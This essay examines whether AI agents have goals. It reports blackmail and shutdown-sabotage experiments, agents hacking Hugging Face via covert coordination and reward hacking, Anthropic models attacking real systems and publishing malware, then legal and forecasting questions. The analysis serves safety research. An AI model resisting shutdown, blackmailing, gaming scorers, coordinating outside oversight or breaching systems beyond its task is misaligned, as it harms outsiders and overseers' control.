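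Lynch and colleagues also tried versions in which the replacement would have the same goal. A system that cared only about American industry would have no reason to prevent its own replacement in that case. Some models still resorted to blackmail, but less often. Taken at face value, this suggests that those models aimed to stay in operation, although nobody had assigned them that goal.

The scenario also makes blackmail easy to predict, because the model's inbox contains little besides a threat and a secret. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that putting the important facts side by side may have made blackmail seem the expected move. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it had written that the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it had written that it was in a test. The model may have behaved better because it believed it was being watched.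 But a model that was only continuing a story would also blackmail less often, since stories about an AI that recognises a test tend to go differently.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees were forming sentences, but recordings later showed that one of them, Nim, was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think the AI studies repeat several of the same mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, and describing models as wanting things without a theory of what would count as wanting.

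The complaint about anecdotes applies better to an older test. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often said that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls his version "wildly misleading". The researchers had steered the model towards TaskRabbit. *Agentic Misalignment*, by contrast, reports rates over many runs and varies the conditions, so the lack of a theory is the more serious objection to it. Shanahan and colleagues' point about role play also applies here, because a blackmail email does harm whether or not the model sending it has goals.

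### Models that ignored a shutdown message

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems, warned them that asking for the next one would shut down their computer, and asked them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. When the researchers left out the request to allow it, o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

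Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without being told which mattered more. They added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unsolved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, because the shutdown was just as final under the clearer instruction.

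Palisade replied with tests of more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Some still interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to, up to 97% of the time in one condition, so ambiguous instructions don't explain every case. Resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt emphasised the instruction and whether it suggested that the model would never run again. If self-preservation were a firm aim, resistance should not depend so much on wording. A model that had learned to finish its problems above all else would also sabotage a shutdown, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

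### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out other routes, and the agents were supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

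Some agents with impossible tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They got into the company's production systems and obtained credentials and some private data.

Most of these agents didn't need anything from Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they calculated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

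In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for the test, and thought they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated independently for six days, concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These counts are rough, because an AI model produced them and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. The investigators also noticed that this model tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, which makes it especially hard to rely on for judging the agents' motives.

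In August OpenAI attributed the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing.

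That description fits the group better than it fits some of its members. Agents persuaded others to end their own runs in ways that would reveal how the scorer worked. One of those persuaded still had a large budget and hesitated. But it had seen a flag obtained by cheating and thought the scorer would disqualify it, so it wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another agent, which had first proposed this kind of experiment, cancelled its own because it gave more weight to the risk to its score than to the benefit to the others. When the agent that started the main message board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task.

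An agent that gives up its own chance of passing to help others pass is no longer simply pursuing its assigned task. Its new goal came from requests by other agents trying to pass the same test, not from a person or from the agent alone. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents worked in teams. That training could also have taught agents to treat a message from a peer as an instruction.

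At least one agent knew the attack broke the rules, so ignorance doesn't explain it. The agent wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent declined to take part. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but gave up the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

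### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models. All four occurred in hacking tests from the same outside company, in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. In fact, a configuration error had left the internet open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

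| Model | What happened to the task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It got onto the real internet early in the run | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Concluded that the internet was a replica, attacked neighbouring systems and got into one, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
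| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag | In four separate runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Tried to abandon the task, couldn't because of a software fault, and later broke into an outsider's machine |

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the systems as real for about 1% of its actions.

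Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the agents explained away signs that the targets were real, and to recklessness in completing a task. It found no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task". The research organisation METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

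### Civilisation, colleague or text

Rao describes two extreme accounts of the Hugging Face attack. In one, it was an early outbreak of machine civilisation; in the other, it was an ordinary security failure caused by weak isolation and exposed credentials. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in his interview with Sutton that models have goals, is close to the first. He told his listeners that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI in three months, each from the ashes of the last. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such wording inflammatory in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*

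OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the server in early July, and the agents that ran afterwards found their own ways to communicate. The same model in the same situation could have produced similar behaviour twice without passing anything on, so the similarity doesn't establish that each group inherited something from the one before, as "civilisation" implies. Some inheritance did occur later, when a new wave of agents found the surviving message board and adopted its method of signing messages.

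Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues more modestly that thinking of agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than thinking of them as stochastic parrots. Someone who expected them to act like people would not be surprised that they divided up work, argued and made sacrifices for the group, while someone who saw only a program would need a separate explanation for each. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance and doesn't claim that agents have feelings.

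Comparing agents with people also leads to predictions that failed. If 1,200 human contractors discovered that their colleagues were breaking into another company, one would expect somebody to tell the employer. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Describing agents in human terms therefore gives a useful first guess about how they cooperate, but it can mislead people about what will restrain them.

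Salvaggio thinks that a model can gradually reinterpret a prohibition as it writes, and that describing agents in human terms hides how they go wrong. One of Anthropic's experiments supports him. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript and added a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. People absorbed in their work also drift from instructions, but rarely this quickly.

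Critics also worry that talk of rogue agents excuses the companies that build them. Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be responsible, and nobody would need to show that the interns lacked minds. Another critic, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness and calls sentient AI "vanishingly unlikely". Goedecke thinks this goes further than Seth's arguments justify. Even if Seth is right, agents could still have goals unless having a goal requires consciousness, and none of the criteria that researchers can test today assume that it does.

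The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends attributing goals to agents when doing so leads to predictions researchers can test, such as predictions about whether the agents would have stopped if they had known how OpenAI was grading them. Testing what would have changed the agents' behaviour is a better way to settle the matter than choosing between "civilisation" and "text".

### Would the agents have stopped?

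Telling the agents at Hugging Face that only the flag counted could have shown whether they were trying to pass the test. If they were, an agent that already had its flag would have submitted it, and the group would have had no further reason to study the scorer or continue the attack. An agent that continued anyway would have had some other aim. There is no public record of anyone running this experiment. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it. The agents' reasoning suggests that the instruction might have stopped many of them, since OpenAI found that in many cases agents kept working after finding the flag because they had mistaken ideas about the grader.

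Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own incidents by replaying parts of the transcripts with changes. Claude Opus 4.7 went on to access the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model was responding to whether it had permission, and had assumed that it did.

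Mythos 5 was harder to stop. At the point where it settled on publishing the malicious package, extra evidence that the internet was real made it acknowledge this possibility more often, from about 11% of the time to 88%. But it took the next step about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Only a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays. This suggests that it was still trying to complete the exercise and had given too little weight to the harm, since a model determined to harm real systems would have had no reason to look for a simulated one.

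The clearest evidence of what happens without the task comes from the internal research model, which went on to attack other people's systems after its target went down. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the target went down, with instructions changed to let the model end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that a fault had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 asked to stop eight times before it ran out of budget. If these models had wanted access to other people's systems for its own sake, they would have had little reason to stop.

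However, offering models an exit without a penalty doesn't show exactly what they were pursuing. A model whose goal was to complete the task might take the exit because the task was impossible, and a model whose goal was to avoid a bad score would take it too. To distinguish them, researchers could offer an exit that lowers the model's score, or a passing score for a task it hasn't completed.

Training also affected how far models went to finish a task. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward a model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A copy trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, designed to teach such limits, averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared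 with 4.1 for Mythos 5. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested attacked the site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. These results fit a learned habit of finishing tasks by any means better than they fit a separate, shared ambition.

Simulations have the same weakness as the blackmail scene. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about its surroundings was fake.

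The real incidents show that agents will take an assigned task much too far, even harming outsiders after noting in their reasoning that they might cause harm. The incidents provide much less evidence about goals that outlast the task, because the agents seldom succeeded. At Hugging Face, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, probably before they could submit their answers. Nobody saw what those agents would have done with their access after receiving a passing score.

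## Can a system make a consequential decision without having a goal?

Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in regardless of what the agents were trying to achieve. Much simpler systems, such as the coin wired to a shop's payment software, also affect people, and nobody thinks those systems want anything.

An output can take effect in three ways. A person may rely on it, as when a tenant sends her landlord a letter that a model wrote. An institution may treat it as final, by rule or by habit. Or software may execute it, as when a harness runs a refund agent's tool calls. Even if a system only answers questions and makes no tool calls, people and institutions can act on its answers.

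### A passenger who believed a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights there and back, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating that policy.

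In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another.

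Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. None of this depends on whether the chatbot had a goal. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so it may have been a language model or a set of stored replies, but the damages of $650.88 would have been the same either way.

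The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the chatbot's answer changed Moffatt's decision. The chatbot itself didn't decide whether Moffatt would fly or whether the airline would pay.

### A score that banks nearly always follow

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. One could argue that SCHUFA only makes a prediction and the bank makes the decision.

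The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. The judges noted that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court declined to treat the score as mere preparation because doing so would leave a gap in the law's protection. A bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated a score, and the agency could have replied that it had decided nothing.

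Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on what the lender does with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads their files and refuses 55. Even if SCHUFA sent both banks the same score, calculated in the same way, it would have made a decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. The court did not specify what refusal rate would show that a lender relies "strongly" on the score. It also left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly allows such scoring as an exception.

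### Colorado's "consequential decision"

Colorado law, under *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines a "consequential decision" as a decision, determination or action that affects a person's access to, eligibility for or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The definition also covers prices and terms bad enough to shut someone out. It excludes advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention and routine matters such as sorting customer-service requests, so a refund for a water bottle would almost certainly fall outside it.

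The law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" such a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. After a refusal, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can also ask for a human review, which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

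California's own rules, which start on the same day, have a narrower test. They cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They would not cover a score that a loan officer understands, weighs against the rest of the file and has the power to ignore. Colorado's rules would cover it if it still affected the outcome.

Colorado's law, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, is not yet in force. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. The earlier act applied to tools that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law,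 but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date on November 20.

The state's attorney general published draft rules in October and must adopt final ones by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they apply. The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw considers this too vague for companies to plan around.

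These laws concern how much a system's output contributes to what happens to a person, which depends largely on how willing people are to overrule the output. None of them refers to the system's goals.

### How far people defer to advice

Psychologists measure deference by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and letting them revise:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

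Researchers can measure how much weight people give advice by how far they move from their first estimate toward it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. For example, someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kg, is told 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice in a task of this kind. On average, people gave it a weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

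Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. This reluctance would protect people from bad advice only if they could see the mistakes. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant on an algorithm's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

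Professionals also defer to AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% of the time when it was wrong.

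Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. These experiments predate today's models, and stronger models may make it harder for a reviewer to know when to disagree. Colorado's standard requires a reviewer who can tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones, since overruling the system at random adds errors and never overruling it changes nothing. A legal duty to review doesn't give the reviewer that skill.

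### The Maven targeting system

The most serious dispute about deference concerns the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the US military. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar, imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed how to attack. A person still made the choice, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the user selects a weapon or unit and then orders the strike.

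The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours using Maven. One target was an elementary school in the town of Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other reports put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the main allegation against Maven, which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review made to Bloomberg. The officials said US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected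 Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it isn't clear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The military command responsible had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Since the strike, it has added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These features suggest that software could have made some of the checks users thought it was already making, though adding them is not an admission of fault.

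In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, sources instead blamed people working from old information, who would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. In both accounts, the data were wrong before Maven processed them, but they differ on whether the software made people less likely to notice the error. A paper list with the same error could have led to the same strike. But Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Torpey reports that the pace of the opening attack left less time to confirm targets.

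The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. So outsiders can't check what Maven displayed about the school or how long anyone looked at it. A United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school.

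No party to the dispute claims that Maven wanted to hit a school, or wanted anything. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who thinks "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

### Keeping AI to answering questions

Some researchers have proposed making AI safer by building systems that answer questions and leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user, including the action's likely results and other high-scoring options. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays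 a route but doesn't drive the car, so the driver can ignore a route that goes through a lake.

A tool's safety depends on whether its user has the time and information to reject a bad answer. The driver can see the lake, but Maven's users apparently couldn't see that the base had become a school.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that people will turn tools into agents because agents perform better. One reason is speed, since a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The other is that choosing actions can make a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will usually learn more than one that accepts whatever it receives. Banning a system from acting on the outside world would remove the first advantage,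 but a system that only answers questions could still gain the second by making such choices internally.

Companies have since turned their chatbots into agents, which largely supports gwern's argument. But the argument is a prediction about what competition will favour, so it doesn't show that a useful tool is impossible or that a law couldn't protect one. It also leaves out a simpler way for a tool to gain an agent's influence, which is for people to get into the habit of following it. Banks did this with SCHUFA's score, which then settled loan applications without any new software.

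### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, the means to act, and goals, and want to keep the intelligence while removing as much of the other two as possible. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

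An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would write. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and look for an explanation of why they did. If an archive contains a thousand messages stating that a refund has gone through, the refunds may have gone through, or clerks may send this message automatically, and the system should give a probability for each explanation. Treating text as evidence in this way would also keep the system from adopting the aims of the people who wrote it.

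Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit, such as 1%. Because no person would review the estimate before it took effect, the Scientist AI would be making consequential decisions, although people would have chosen the limit and the system would have no preference about which actions were allowed.

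In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations, to develop the design. It planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In January 2026 he told Fortune that the work had made him much more optimistic that AI without hidden goals is possible, but a founder's optimism is weak evidence. A stronger test would be whether the guardrail catches harmful actions by agents as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face, and does so fast enough that companies keep it switched on.

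### When a forecast changes the outcome

An honest predictor can face a choice that accuracy doesn't settle. Suppose a central bank publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the estimate is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, they panic and the chance is 95%. Estimates of 5% and 95% would therefore both be accurate, but the bank's survival depends on which one the system gives.

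Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $f(q)$ be the chance of a run after the system publishes the forecast $q$. A forecast is stable if $q=f(q)$, because the system would have no reason to revise it after seeing the results. The expected squared error, which counts the forecast's own influence, is

$$E(q)=f(q)\,(1-q)^2+\big(1-f(q)\big)\,q^2$$

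This comes to 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%, so scoring the system on accuracy doesn't favor either forecast. If the developers keep retraining the system on the latest results, its first forecast determines which of the two it settles on. If it first publishes 30%, runs happen 5% of the time, so its forecast moves to 5% and stays there. If it first publishes 60%, its forecast ends up at 95%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable answer if the world responds weakly enough to the prediction. With squared error, the response is weak enough if a one-point change in the forecast never changes the chance of a run by more than some fixed amount below one point. If $f(q)=0.05+0.5q$, for example, a system that starts at 60% moves to 35%, then 22.5%, and eventually settles at 10%. The panic at 50% breaks this condition because a tiny change in the forecast can move the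 chance by 90 points. There may also be no accurate forecast. If regulators rescue the bank whenever the forecast reaches 50%, and the chance of a run is 5% with a rescue and 95% without one, every forecast is wrong.

A system that takes its own influence into account can do worse than pick arbitrarily. Suppose a panic makes a run 99% likely instead of 95%. A forecast of 99% now has an expected error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for the forecast of 5%, because the outcome is more certain. A system that chose forecasts by their expected score would therefore cause the run. It might also lie. In the example that settles at 10%, the accurate forecast has an expected error of 0.09, but publishing 0% lowers the chance of a run to 5% and the error to 0.05. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*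 (2023) that scoring methods that reward honesty when a forecast has no influence usually stop doing so when it has some.

This incentive appears when developers score published forecasts against what happened next and train the system on those scores. Training on existing text doesn't create it, but a predictor trained only that way still has to output a number. Chance or a pattern in old news reports may determine that number, in which case the predictor decides the bank's fate without having a goal.

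In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a way to remove the incentive. Software hides the system's answers from everyone at random times, and developers score only the hidden answers. The system is then rewarded for predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can make the published forecasts inaccurate. For example, suppose a bank run has a 20% chance of happening if no forecast is published. The system will answer 20%, and publishing that answer keeps depositors calm and lowers the true chance to 5%.

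The system could instead report how the chance of a run depends on what the central bank publishes, much as Karnofsky's tool lists the results of each option. The central bank would then have to choose between two accurate forecasts, and it has a reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

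## What does deciding well require beyond fluent text?

To report how the chance of a bank run depends on the published forecast, a system needs information about what forecasts cause. Records of past forecasts can be misleading. Suppose economists with access to a bank's private accounts published gloomy forecasts whenever the accounts looked bad. In the records, runs would follow gloomy forecasts even if no depositor had read them. A model that learned to imitate these economists could write a gloomy forecast by chance, then treat its own forecast as evidence that the accounts are bad.

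### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could from these records. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has chosen one, it predicts a prize.

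The model goes wrong when it takes the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and its choice becomes part of the text it predicts from. In the records, the prize was there whenever the expert chose box 1, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. More records wouldn't help, because the model already matches them exactly.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning changes that it made and not facts that it observed. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what turns out to be inside. The two ways of updating are

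$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\quad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The first includes $P(a\mid\theta)$, the chance that the expert would choose this box if the prize were at $\theta$. That is evidence only if whoever chose the box knew where the prize was. The second formula leaves it out, so the model still gives each location 50% after choosing, and learns the answer when it looks inside.

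The same error can keep a model from learning from the results it sees. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among five levers without knowing how often each pays out. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the probability it assigns to lever 3 being best rises from 20% to 33%, because experts usually pull the best lever. If it treats the pull as an intervention, that probability falls to 8%. In one run without the remedy, the imitator pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20. In all three runs shown with the remedy, it chose the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds.

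A refund agent could make this mistake by writing "I've checked, and the payment went through" without checking. In transcripts of human clerks, that sentence usually comes after a check, so the agent may continue as if the payment had gone through. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the text already contains what the expert knew, so an agent that looks up the payment first is much safer. They also describe training the error out by having an expert state what they would have done at each point the model reaches. This requires a live expert, and they considered doing the same from records alone an open problem. Reinforcement learning should help too, because it scores the results of the model's own choices.

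Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar habit in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They gave it a record of random button presses in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest version, with 2 billion weights, pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. The version with 27 billion weights did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from prediction training. When the record contained few repetitions, reinforcement learning cut the smallest version's rate from 70% to 35%.

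### Predicting what will follow

An agent that avoids this error still needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Sutton told Patel that language models lack one, since they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents must have one. Their theorem concerns agents that pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Whatever the goal, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of this chance, with an error of at most

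$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent has to choose between two goals. For example, the mouse on the ice, which slips on a quarter of its moves, might have to commit to slipping at most $k$ times in the next 100 moves or to slipping more than $k$ times. A competent mouse commits to whichever is likelier. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 25, it has learned how slippery the ice is. With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula implies that the slip rate estimated from the mouse's choices is within 6.5 percentage points of the true rate.

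The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of wiping a database, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of almost five in 1,000. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the action can wipe the database.

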